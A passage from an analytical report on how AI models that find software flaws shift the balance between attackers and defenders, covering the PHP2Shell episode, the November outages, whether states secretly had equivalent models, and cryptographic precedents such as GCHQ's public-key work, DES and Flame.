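| 2 days | 1 day | 71% | 2.0 |

By this second measure, owners who patch faster are safer than they were against the slow attacker, with 2 days of exposure instead of 7. Whether faster patching is enough therefore depends on how many targets an attacker can handle at once, which is one of the changes supported by only moderate evidence.

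The calculation assumes that owners start patching at once, that every unpatched machine has the same chance of getting the fix on any given day, that the exploit works on all unpatched machines, and that every owner patches eventually. If a tenth of the machines never get the fix, the vulnerable share never falls below 10 percent, and the average exposure grows for as long as those machines stay in use. With a zero-day, every machine is vulnerable because no fix exists yet.

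The calculation also leaves out defences other than the patch. In the July case, WordPress forced automatic updates on affected sites, which probably cut $h$ to far less than 14 days. Wordfence gave its paying customers a firewall rule against the attack on the day of the patch, but users of its free version had to wait until August 16 (*wp2shell Aftermath*, 2026).

### The case for attackers now and defenders later

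Many specialists expect cheap discovery of software flaws to help attackers at first and defenders eventually. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), dated June 22, takes a similar position and bears the names of six senior officials from the five countries. The officials expect AI to improve defence "over time", but say it already lowers barriers for attackers and shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its use. They write of the coming change that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They urge organisations to disconnect whatever need not be online, patch faster, replace unsupported systems and tighten control over who can log in, and concede that none of this advice is new. Because they give no figures, readers can only take the warning as an informed judgement, though some of the officials work for agencies that break into computers themselves and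 may know more than they can publish.

Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, sets out the short-run case in more detail. He expects attackers to have equivalent models soon, citing Anthropic's estimate of six to 18 months. He adds that defenders have to find and fix every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. He also argues that flaws take longer to fix than to find, because software makers and their customers have to get through procurement, certification and approval before they can change anything. A joint report by three American security organisations, to which the former NSA hacking chief Rob Joyce contributed, similarly predicted that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term (quoted in CyberScoop).

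The first premise has held up well. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos Preview on many tests, and freely downloadable models have been following some months behind. The second is too simple. An attacker needs only one flaw to get in, but usually has to take several more steps to reach anything valuable, and CSIS points out that each step gives defenders a chance to notice. If a defender had a 20 percent chance of catching each of five steps, about two out of three intrusions would fail. These chances help a bank a great deal but are of little use to a small company where nobody is watching for intruders.

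Slow repair is the strongest part of the case. Krishnan uses it to argue against an older scholarly view that attackers do well in cyberspace because defenders manage their systems badly, not because attack is inherently easier. But procurement rules and approval timelines are part of management, so his evidence fits the view he rejects. He is more convincing when he says that no amount of spending on defensive AI will reform such institutions in the short term.

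The long-run case for defenders also assumes that a program contains a limited number of flaws and that repairing one stops every attacker from using it. The maker must be able to search the code before anyone else sees it, with a model at least as good as the attackers'. New code must not add flaws faster than the maker removes them, and the repairs have to reach the machines that run the program.

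Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied the general form of this question in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They asked what happens when both sides invest more, and found in a simple model of software flaws that growing investment favours attackers while it is low and defenders once it is high. A toy calculation shows why. Suppose that each side finds any given flaw with probability $p$, independently of the other. The chance that the attacker knows a flaw which the defender has missed is then

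$$p(1-p)$$

As both sides search more, the number of useful flaws the attacker holds rises and then falls. In a program with 1,000 flaws, the attacker holds about 90 useful ones when $p$ is 10 percent, 250 at 50 percent, 90 again at 90 percent, and only about ten at 99 percent.

Ten flaws may still be enough for an attacker, however. For the attacker to expect fewer than one, $p$ has to exceed 99.9 percent, so in a large program the defender gains the advantage only when $p$ is very high. But the assumption of independence understates the defender's advantage. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a defender who searches first will remove most of what the attacker would have found. That is a strong reason for defenders to have the best model early, since those with only last year's model will be at a disadvantage.

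### Old devices, new code and tired volunteers

Software that nobody updates is the clearest exception to the long-run argument, because its flaws never get fixed. In Gordon Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks explains that power plants and water systems rarely update because a change in one component may break others. Krishnan adds pacemakers and the control systems of nuclear plants, which nobody can simply restart to install a patch. Casey Ellis, who founded the security company Bugcrowd, describes a similar problem with forgotten firmware and with routers whose manufacturers went out of business long ago, leaving no one to write a fix.

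Such devices become less safe with every improvement in the models unless their owners isolate or replace them. In a note on the PHP flaws of October 2026, Sanabria, a security practitioner, rated old routers and office appliances a low risk as long as they are not exposed to networks the owner does not trust. But many owners do not know what devices they have connected.

Newly written code is the most promising case for defenders. Developers can check it with a model before release, when a repair costs little and no customer has to install a fix. The curl result described earlier, in which Mythos Preview found almost nothing that other AI scanners had missed, gives some idea of what this might achieve. But curl is small and unusually well maintained, and no one has published a comparable measurement for a large commercial product.

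A software maker checks its code with the models available at release, but attackers can search the same code later with better ones, so a single check is not enough. The amount of new code is also growing. Lucas Nelson, an investor in security companies, told Gordon Goldstein that each advance in AI "expands the attack surface itself".

Open-source software falls between the two. Volunteers maintain much of it in their spare time, and besides finding flaws, they have to check each report, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and get it to the people who use the code. Krishnan notes that a flaw in an email program may come from a shared library that dozens of other programs also depend on, so several groups of maintainers have to coordinate.

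A team that can handle five reports a week but receives twenty will have a backlog of 780 after a year, however accurate the reports are. For each report in the queue, someone outside the project also knows of the flaw and may accidentally reveal it. AI can help write the repairs, and Anthropic's use of human reviewers is one way to limit the flow of reports. But by April, software makers had patched hardly any of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, so repair was then the bottleneck.

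### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 defenders faced all of these problems at once. Security researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs behind a large share of the world's websites, including those built with WordPress. The flaws let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) counts them among those that AI discovered. Details leaked before a planned coordinated disclosure, as *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported, and the PHP project released its patches on October 21. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) says the small team of maintainers had long been aware of the problem. They may not have realised what an attacker could do with it, but here too the delay was more in fixing the problem than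 in finding it.

Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on October 17, four days before the fix, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. By the next day the count was in the millions. The same article reports that Japanese banks and airlines took services offline as a precaution.

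Hardly any of the attempts seem to have worked. As of October 22, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cyber agency, said its planners had been "expecting a much faster track of the attackers". One security startup said it had built a working exploit in less than a day, but Sanabria judged that none of the publicly available exploits worked.

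Confirmed facts were scarce for days. The security firm Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws and then withdrew the claim, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One researcher recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, but he had deliberately set them up to favour the attacker. The American cyber agency CISA added the flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on October 26. But Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, found that CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation too, so the listing doesn't show that any attack succeeded.

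The first detailed report of real damage came on October 28. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) relays findings by the Israeli security company Dream about an attacker with suspected links to China. The attacker had a list of 240 selected targets in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea and gained full control of 25, three of them in a network affiliated with the American government. The machines were firewalls that contained PHP, so their owners could not simply install the PHP project's patch and had to rely on the firewall's maker.

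Dream thinks AI helped, because it found Claude Code and settings for two Chinese models on the attacker's systems, along with nearly 40 scripts in a suspiciously uniform style. This is reasonable evidence that AI wrote some of the tools, but it doesn't show whether a competent team would have managed without AI.

The mass exploitation that many had feared did not follow. Alspach's *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) reported on October 27 that it had apparently not occurred, and Irei was still asking in December whether the response had been an overreaction. Two plausible explanations are that the flaws were hard to exploit reliably and that the alarm made many owners patch quickly.

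Dream observed the attack on the firewalls four days after the patch. By the earlier formula, 82 percent of machines would still have been vulnerable at that point if owners patched half of the remaining ones every 14 days, and 25 percent if they did so every 2 days. Fast patching could therefore have protected many machines. But there are no published measurements of how fast people patched, so nobody can say how much of the good outcome was due to effort and how much to luck with these particular flaws. Sanabria leaned towards luck, with the caveat "SO FAR".

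### The November outages

Fast patching also carries risk, because any change to a working system can break it. On November 11, an outage at Microsoft interrupted email and other workplace services around the world. Failures at JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the NSA followed within about a week, and the FAA failure grounded aircraft for hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions.

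Many people on social media suspected that an attack had caused the outages. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that hackers had caused them. An attack breached an unclassified CIA system in the same period, but the evidence does not tie it to the outages. No one has shown that AI systems brought the services down, and Microsoft denied that AI caused its own outage.

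The outages are linked to AI indirectly. Organisations are rushing to install fixes for flaws that AI tools have found, and rushed fixes cause glitches. The evidence for this is strongest at the NSA, where the director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the failure. For the other organisations, this explanation is a plausible guess. Brett Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, finds it more alarming that no attacker was involved, because systems that fail without one have a reliability problem.

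Installing more patches would cause more outages, even if organisations took as much care with each one as before. If one patch in a hundred breaks something, an organisation that installs 100 patches a year has about one failure a year, and one that installs 300 has about three. Cutting the time for testing would also raise the share of patches that fail. After a failed update, operators of hospitals or power grids may patch more slowly, which leaves their systems exposed for longer to the flaws that patches are meant to fix.

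### Which attackers gain most

CSIS argues that AI helps moderately skilled attackers most, citing an assessment by CrowdStrike, which named the ransomware group Akira and North Korea's state hackers as examples. Such groups can check and correct a model's output, but they used to lack the people to work fast and on many targets. Beginners cannot spot the model's mistakes. The leading states could already do most of what the models offer, so AI only refines their methods. When the Russian group Fancy Bear built an AI model into its malware, CrowdStrike saw no meaningful increase in effectiveness.

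The Mexican case fits this well, since one capable person directed every stage of the intrusion and did work that would normally have taken a team. The history of ransomware fits too. Krishnan recalls that the criminals who attacked the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 got in with a password from an earlier breach but needed an extensive criminal organisation to collect the ransom. A model that writes exploits does not supply that organisation, and a group like Akira already has one.

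The argument about beginners may not last, because it depends on their inability to notice errors, and much of the evidence comes from cheap criminal chatbots that are far weaker than the frontier models of late 2026. An agent that can test its own exploits relies less on a knowledgeable user. Krishnan and Hendrycks both worry most about non-state attackers, and Krishnan expects a "motivated amateur" with a Mythos-class model to do quickly what took the Colonial Pipeline group much longer. The break-in at Hugging Face makes it hard to maintain CSIS's judgement that attacks by autonomous AI are "largely aspirational".

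The claim about leading states is harder to check because CrowdStrike can only assess operations that somebody detected. If an intelligence service used AI to find more zero-days and then used them sparingly, security companies would have few operations to detect. AI could also let a service pursue more targets without making it more skilled, because the number of its experts has always limited how many it could pursue.

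## What it would mean for a state to have an equivalent capability

People who claim that states already had "the same capability" as Mythos may mean that states could break into the same places, had built such a model themselves, had a company's permission to use one, or had copied one. A state can have any of these without the others, so evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

### Four senses of "equivalent"

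A state has *equal results* if it can reach the same targets as an attacker with the best AI, by whatever means, including human experts and bought exploits. The makers of Stuxnet got into an Iranian nuclear site years before any language model could write an exploit. Many states can now buy a narrower version of this capability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in April that about 100 countries had bought commercial intrusion software, up from 80 in 2023, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). SC Media UK's *State hackers eclipse criminal gangs in UK attacks* notes that products such as Pegasus and Predator were once used mainly on journalists and dissidents, but their targets now include bankers and wealthy executives. A state that buys such a product can get into the devices the product covers, but depends on the seller for everything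 else.

A state has an *equal model* if it has secretly built an AI model as capable as the best commercial ones. Having the model does not guarantee equal results. Anthropic owns Mythos but has no spies to choose targets or keep an intrusion going for years, and a government research institute with a large data centre could be in the same position. The definition also needs to specify a date and whether the state's model is being compared with companies' public models or their internal ones. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) points out that AI companies often have internal models far ahead of their public ones. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI had a model with gold-medal mathematics skills that it did not plan to release for months. A secret state model could therefore match every model on sale and still be behind the companies' internal ones.

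*Early access* means using a company's model before the public can, or without the restrictions placed on public users. A state does not need a comparable model of its own to have it. In April, the NSA's British counterparts said they could use Mythos Preview through AISI, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) explains that "access" can cover several arrangements. An agency might use a service that the company controls, run a copy inside a government environment, or have the model only for testing the security of classified networks. Access can also end suddenly. In June, parts of the NSA lost the use of Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The government later lifted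 them.

A state has a *copied capability* if it relies on stolen, imitated or freely downloadable models. It needs computers to run them, but it doesn't need its own AI company or anyone's permission. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch AI also reports that GLM 5.3 built working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each cost roughly $1,000.

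By these measurements, open models are still half a year behind, although Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, says they have closed the gap. Half a year matters little to an attacker whose targets haven't updated their software in five years. Nobody can withdraw a model that a state has already downloaded, whereas the NSA could lose its access to Mythos 5.

In one borderline case, an agency might download an open-weight model and train it further on its own collection of exploits. The capability would still be mostly copied, because someone else did the expensive initial training, but outsiders could easily mistake the result for an equal model.

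### Lewis's argument

The best-known argument that states already had this capability is James Lewis's essay for CEPA, which divides attackers into three classes. Lewis writes that the leading cyber powers, including Russia, China, the United States, Britain and Israel, already had comparable abilities, though "more expensive and perhaps less universal" ones. Advanced criminals, mostly Russian-speaking ransomware groups, can probably match some of what those powers do, and AI will make their work cheaper and let them do more of it. The third class, states without dedicated hacking units and criminals without resources, will benefit most.

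Lewis thinks the leading powers have little to gain from Mythos because they already succeed often. America's main opponents employ thousands of hackers, perhaps tens of thousands. China has broken into tens of millions of household devices, as well as leading research facilities and critical infrastructure. Mythos would make such work cheaper and free people to do more of it, but he expects the additional losses to be marginal. He thinks fear of escalation keeps the major powers from more destructive attacks in peacetime, and a better tool does not remove that fear. He therefore expects the immediate effect to be a surge in crime, and he worries most about banks, which have so far protected themselves better than most organizations.

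This is an argument for equal results, since Lewis writes about hackers and how often they succeed and never claims that an agency had built a language model. His evidence is thin even for that. Apart from well-known Chinese intrusions, he relies on a success rate that nobody outside the agencies can measure. A high rate may also reflect how the agencies choose their targets, because a service that attacks only systems it expects to breach will nearly always succeed, even if it couldn't breach most of the world's systems.

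Several others come close to his view. CSIS concludes from the attacks seen so far that AI has contributed efficiency more than innovation. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) calls Mythos "a real but incremental step", but warns that people tend to overlook large changes that arrive in small steps. Blank, in *Anthropic Mythos*, makes the bolder claim that some of the flaws Mythos found were exploits that states had built up over decades, but he gives no evidence for it. An agency may have known about the bug that sat in OpenBSD for 27 years and kept it secret, but the bug would look the same if nobody had ever noticed it.

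Rob Joyce, the former head of the NSA's hacking unit, took nearly the opposite position the day after Anthropic's announcement. In *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (Joyce, 2026), he wrote that the model's abilities "exceed almost every human practitioner alive" and would reach adversaries in six to eighteen months. This timeline implies that Russia and China did not already have them. Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, similarly told ChinaTalk that Mythos was by far the best automated system ever built for this work, though he rated it only close to the very best human experts.

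Some of this disagreement is about the meaning of "capability". Joyce worries about attackers who no longer depend on human talent and hours, whereas Lewis describes what large numbers of talented people already achieve. But they also disagree about how much the leading states stand to gain. In *Claude Mythos and AI exploit development*, a podcast by the security company Expel, Greg Notch asks what happens when a top state hacker gets 100 times as many exploits and the automation to use them all. He thinks the consequences would be significant, which is hard to reconcile with Lewis's "marginal".

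### A thousand experts against one model

Invented numbers help show who is right about what. Suppose an agency has 1,000 experts, each of whom produces three exploits a year. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* says a sophisticated exploit can take people days or weeks, so three a year leaves time for finding flaws, testing and failed attempts. The agency would then produce 3,000 exploits a year, or about 58 a week. Suppose also that a model finds 3,000 serious flaws in four weeks, roughly the scale Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview.

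The agency and the model are about equal against one chosen target. If the agency puts 20 experts on a foreign ministry for six months, it gets about 30 exploits, and a difficult break-in may need a chain of three or four. The model might be ready in days, but a few months' delay often doesn't matter for an operation meant to collect secrets for years. The experts may even do better, because the models that Irregular tested solved none of its hardest challenges and have made little progress at staying undetected.

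Against many targets, the comparison depends on how many of its flaws the model can turn into exploits.

| Share of flaws the model turns into exploits | Model's exploits per week | Compared with the agency's 58 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | about a quarter |
| 8% | 60 | about the same |
| 72% | 540 | more than nine times |

Published results fall at both ends of this range. War on the Rocks reports a 72.4 percent success rate for Mythos Preview, but that figure seems to come from Anthropic's Firefox test, which left out the browser's sandbox. In Anthropic's broader test on open-source projects, only ten of about 600 crashes (under 2 percent) led to full control. But that test allowed one run per starting point, and a real attacker would try the promising flaws repeatedly. It is therefore uncertain whether the model could have out-produced a thousand experts in April 2026. Models have since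 become much better at building exploits, so the agency probably compares less favorably now.

The difference in cost is clearer. If an expert costs $400,000 a year including equipment and support, each of the agency's exploits costs about $133,000. Mythos Preview's Linux exploit cost less than $2,000. OODA Loop's *Claude Mythos shows why technological advancement outpaces risk mitigation* argues from such figures that high-end hacking has become a commodity. One success isn't enough to estimate an average cost, but even if nine in ten attempts failed and each attempt cost $2,000, a working exploit would cost $20,000, less than a sixth of the agency's cost.

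The agency is also slow to recover from losses. Blank expects intelligence services to lose sources as software makers patch the flaws that the models find. If patches made 1,000 of the agency's exploits useless, its experts would need four months to replace them. The model would need about two weeks at the highest rate in the table. To work faster, the agency would have to find and train more experts, while the model's owner could rent more computers.

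Lewis's argument therefore holds up well for single, important targets. He largely concedes that it is weaker for large numbers of targets when he writes "more expensive and perhaps less universal", because cost and breadth determine whether an intelligence service can watch fifty ministries or five thousand companies.

### The argument for a secret model

A more ambitious claim is that some agency had an equal model before the public heard of Mythos. The argument for it has four premises:

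1. Intelligence agencies have secretly led public research before.
2. They have the money and the staff to build a frontier model.
3. They could have hidden the project.
4. They had reason to start early.

The precedents come largely from cryptography, so their relevance depends on how similar AI is to it. One commenter in the online discussion *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs* notes that the NSA once had by far the most resources in cryptography and first pick of the talent, but thinks the American military's general lead in high technology ended long ago. Marketing AI Institute summarises a related point by Buchanan, that the Defense Department funded the internet, the microprocessor and GPS from the start, but not modern AI. An agency could still have caught up in AI, but it would have started without the advantage it had in the older cases.

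Evidence about a state's money and staff includes budgets, chip purchases and the careers of researchers who leave AI companies for government. The NSA has scientists. Its publication *The Cutting Edge of Classified* (2024) describes the agency's research arm as the largest in-house research group in the American intelligence community and features an expert on language models. But understanding such models is much easier than training one at the frontier. Fortune (2024) reported that the CIA used commercial models for Osiris, an AI tool that thousands of intelligence analysts were using by 2024. This is only weak evidence against a secret model, because Osiris worked with unclassified material and most other experiments were secret.

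Whether a state could hide the project depends mainly on the hardware. AI companies already keep unreleased models secret for months, but the commenter quoted above doubts that a government could build giant data centres without anybody noticing. Electricity use, satellite images and chip sales could all reveal them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration and at least three AI companies kept their talks about AI and encryption secret for months. This is only modest evidence that a government could hide the data centres, because it is far easier to hide conversations for months than a construction site for years.

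The evidence is mixed on whether agencies had reason to start early. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he and his colleagues had concluded by 2020 that AI could, at least in theory, help at every step of a hacking operation. He also said that the Biden administration, in which he served, had "high conviction" that something like Mythos was coming. People inside the NSA sounded less prepared. Gilbert Herrera, the head of the NSA's research directorate, spoke of "beyond belief" leaps in AI in The Record's *The NSA's research chief on emerging tech* (2023). Lyons reports that Joyce told an audience in 2024 not to worry about a "zero-day AI armageddon", but a year later expected AI to be writing exploits by 2026 at the latest. Neither man could have revealed a secret programme, but secrecy didn't require them to make these remarks.

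The precedents make a secret model more plausible, but only the other three premises are strictly necessary to the argument. If each of the three had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be one in eight. The true figure would be higher because the premises are not really independent. An agency with a strong enough reason to build the model would look harder for the money. Even if all three were true, they would show only that an agency could have built the model, not that it did.

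### What can count as evidence

Secrecy makes the claim hard to refute because most of what outsiders see would look the same either way. Probability theory gives a way to handle this. If $M$ stands for "the agency has a secret model" and $E$ for something outsiders observe, then

$$\frac{P(M\mid E)}{P(\text{not }M\mid E)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)}\times\frac{P(E\mid M)}{P(E\mid\text{not }M)}$$

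The last fraction is the probability of the observation if a secret model exists, divided by its probability if none exists. When the NSA declines to comment, as Shepparton News reported it did when asked about its tests of Mythos, the fraction is close to one and the odds barely change. The absence of leaks counts slightly against the claim. If a secret model had a 10 percent chance of leaking each year, it would have a 59 percent chance of staying secret for five years, so five years without a leak should reduce the odds by about two fifths. Believers can fairly reply that the agency would hide its model well, which would make the silence weaker evidence against the claim but could not make it evidence for the claim.

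If an agency is eager to use other people's models, that is evidence against it having an equally capable one of its own. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Anthropic staff were working inside the agency to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. An agency with its own equivalent might still want outside models, either to learn what its rivals could soon have or as a cover story, but it would have less reason to work with a supplier that the Pentagon had blacklisted. Similarly, according to Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026), a Beijing-backed group built its attack system around Anthropic's commercial Claude. That is a little surprising if the group had something as good at home.

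Signs of surprise are harder to interpret. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* on December 2 that AI companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in some encryption. VandeHei writes that the companies' progress "spooked" the NSA and that the administration asked them to pause. An agency that the companies had overtaken would react this way, but so might one that already knew the mathematics and feared, as some intelligence officials reportedly did, that China would steal the companies' work.

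Strong evidence for a secret model would include a large government data centre with no convincing purpose, leaked documents describing the training, or a captured set of attack tools with more zero-days than any plausible human team could have produced before 2026. A burst of well-informed warnings to software makers in the years before Mythos, covering flaws of the kind it later found, would be weaker evidence, because a good human team could also have produced them.

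The most informative comparison is one that only an agency can make. The NSA tested Mythos against its other tools and was reportedly impressed by its speed, but the officials who described the trials did not say whether it already knew of the flaws the model found (eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*). *Cybersecurity after Mythos* recalls a question from Dan Geer of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund, about whether one can count software flaws the way one counts frogs in a pond. Biologists catch some frogs, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch carry marks. With $a$ flaws on the agency's list, $b$ on the model's and $m$ on both, the estimated total is

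$$N\approx\frac{ab}{m}$$

Suppose the agency knows 500 flaws in some set of programs and the model finds 1,000. If 50 are on both lists, the agency knew only 5 percent of what the model found, and the programs contain an estimated 10,000 flaws. If 400 are on both, the agency knew 40 percent, and the estimated total is 1,250. These estimates assume that all flaws are equally easy to find. Both sides will tend to find the easy ones, so the real totals are probably higher. A large overlap would support Lewis's view, but only as evidence of equal results, because human experts could have compiled the agency's list.

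## Earlier cases in which intelligence agencies were secretly ahead

The argument that a state secretly has an AI model that can hack starts from precedent. At least twice in the 1970s, people working in secret had an important idea in cryptography years before anyone published it. How strongly those cases support a claim about AI depends on how long the leads lasted and what it took to gain them.

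### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, which somebody had to deliver safely. James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that managing these keys was difficult for the armed forces in the 1960s. Like everyone else, he assumed that the problem had no solution, because an eavesdropper who knew everything the recipient knew would be able to read the message too.

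A Bell Telephone report from 1944 changed Ellis's mind. It described a telephone system in which the receiver of a call adds noise to the line. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, but the receiver knows what noise they added and can subtract it. No shared key is needed, because the receiver takes part in the encryption. Ellis wondered in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and within minutes he had a proof that it could in principle. He wrote it up internally in January 1970.

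Ellis had no practical method, which he blamed on his weak number theory. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and sends out only their product. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but decrypting it requires the two primes, and nobody knew a fast way to recover them from the product.

Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, later found a simple way for two people to create a shared key while an eavesdropper listens. They agree openly on a base $x$ and a modulus $q$, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by $q$. One picks a secret number $a$ and sends $x^a$, the other picks $b$ and sends $x^b$, and each raises the number received to their own secret power. Both arrive at the same result:

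$$(x^b)^a \equiv (x^a)^b \pmod q$$

With $x$ = 3, $q$ = 17 and the secret numbers 4 and 7, they send each other 13 and 11, and both end up with 4. An eavesdropper could break this toy version by trying every possible secret, but that is hopeless when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in June 1976 and the key exchange that November. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method, in April 1977. GCHQ was more than six years ahead on the idea and almost three and a half years ahead on the first practical scheme. Its documented lead on the key exchange is only three months, because Williamson wrote his report in August 1976. Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier.

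Britain did not officially disclose its secret work on public-key cryptography until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. That December, GCHQ's communications security group put online the first of six papers written between 1970 and 1987. The dates come from the agency's own files, but the claim of parallel invention is more credible because Diffie, who had reason to object, accepted it, as Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports.

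GCHQ may have made little use of its lead. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* argues that the British did not see the method as a solution to the key problem, and that they never thought of digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Ellis's statement that the key problem started him thinking. But Ellis claims no credit for signatures, and he deliberately leaves out any uses GCHQ found for the method. He also admits that his colleagues did not anticipate the knapsack schemes, a family of public-key methods that academics published in 1977 and that proved weak.

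### IBM, the NSA and the DES cipher

The longest documented lead involved a cipher that IBM developed after a bank asked it, in the early 1970s, for a way to encrypt messages between the bank's cash machines and a central computer. The NSA gave IBM technical advice on the cipher, which became an American national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected that the eight substitution tables at its core contained a deliberate weakness.

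*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that the IBM team chose the tables in DES to resist an attack that nobody had published, now called differential cryptanalysis. The team, which included Don Coppersmith, knew of the attack by 1974.

In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker gets a machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way, then studies how that difference changes during encryption. DES mixes in its secret key by flipping some of the bits. It flips the same bits in both messages, so the difference between them stays the same. Only the substitution tables change it unpredictably. If a table turns a particular input difference into a particular output difference unusually often, the attacker can look for that pattern in many pairs of messages and start to deduce the key.

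The IBM team therefore limited how strong these patterns could be. For any given input difference, a table has 32 possible pairs of inputs, and the team allowed at most eight of them to produce the same output difference. Each table on the path therefore reduces the chance that a predicted pattern holds to a quarter or less. If a pattern has to pass through 20 tables, its chance is below one in a trillion, assuming the tables are independent, which Coppersmith notes is a simplification.

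Public researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis between 1988 and 1990, about 14 to 16 years after IBM. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir described an attack that could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC. Their method was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds, but the full cipher has 16. They later extended the attack to the full cipher, but it would require the victim's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

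A private company also knew the technique, although the DES case is usually described as an NSA lead. Coppersmith writes that after discussions with the NSA, the team kept its reasons quiet because publishing them would have weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography. He does not say whether the agency had found the technique first. As a precedent for AI, DES is evidence that an agency might persuade a company to stay silent about something they both know. It is weaker evidence that an agency could be well ahead of the best companies.

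The NSA helped to strengthen the cipher's tables but tried to get its key shortened from 64 bits to 48, according to an encyclopaedia article hosted by SolarSPELL, a digital library. The two sides settled on 56 bits, which left 256 times fewer keys to try than 64 bits would have. That would have suited an agency with more computers than anyone else.

### Flame

In May 2012 security researchers found Flame, spyware that had infected computers in the Middle East, most of them in Iran. It could spread by posing as a Windows security update. Windows accepts an update only if it carries a valid digital signature, and Flame had one that appeared to come from Microsoft.

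A signature of this kind covers a short fingerprint of a document, called a hash, rather than the whole document. This is secure only if nobody can make two documents with the same hash. Flame's developers found a way to do this with MD5, an old hash function that a Microsoft licensing service still used. They prepared two certificates with the same hash, one harmless and one malicious. Microsoft's system signed the harmless one, and the signature was also valid for the malicious one.

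Academics already knew that MD5 was weak. Chinese researchers published the first MD5 collision in 2004, and Marc Stevens and colleagues published a much more flexible version in 2007. Stevens, who worked at the Dutch research institute CWI, at first assumed that Flame used his attack, whose code had been public since June 2009. He instead found "an entirely new and unknown variant", which he said had taken "world-class cryptanalysis" to design. CWI thought it reasonable to assume that work on the variant had begun before June 2009, since after that date its designers could have used Stevens's code.

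In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed much of the method from a single surviving certificate. They estimate that each collision took about 40,000 hours on one processor core, roughly 27 times as much computation as the best published attack was expected to need. The design took expertise, but several parts were inefficient, and they report "no indications at all of superior techniques". A university group could have afforded the computers. The Washington Post reported that Flame was a joint American and Israeli operation. Flame shows that at least one state could do original work in cryptography, but not that it was ahead of public researchers.

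However, an agency may know more than its captured malware shows. According to Network Computing, the cryptographer Matt Blaze wrote at the time that he would expect intelligence agencies to be "very reluctant to risk exposing a new cryptanalytic technique" in this way. Fillinger and Stevens partly answer this by noting that Flame's developers had little reason to hold back, because no publicly known method at the time of the forgery could reconstruct such an attack from its results. The developers could also have used the public program if they had worried about revealing what they knew.

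### When outsiders found what the NSA had missed or accepted

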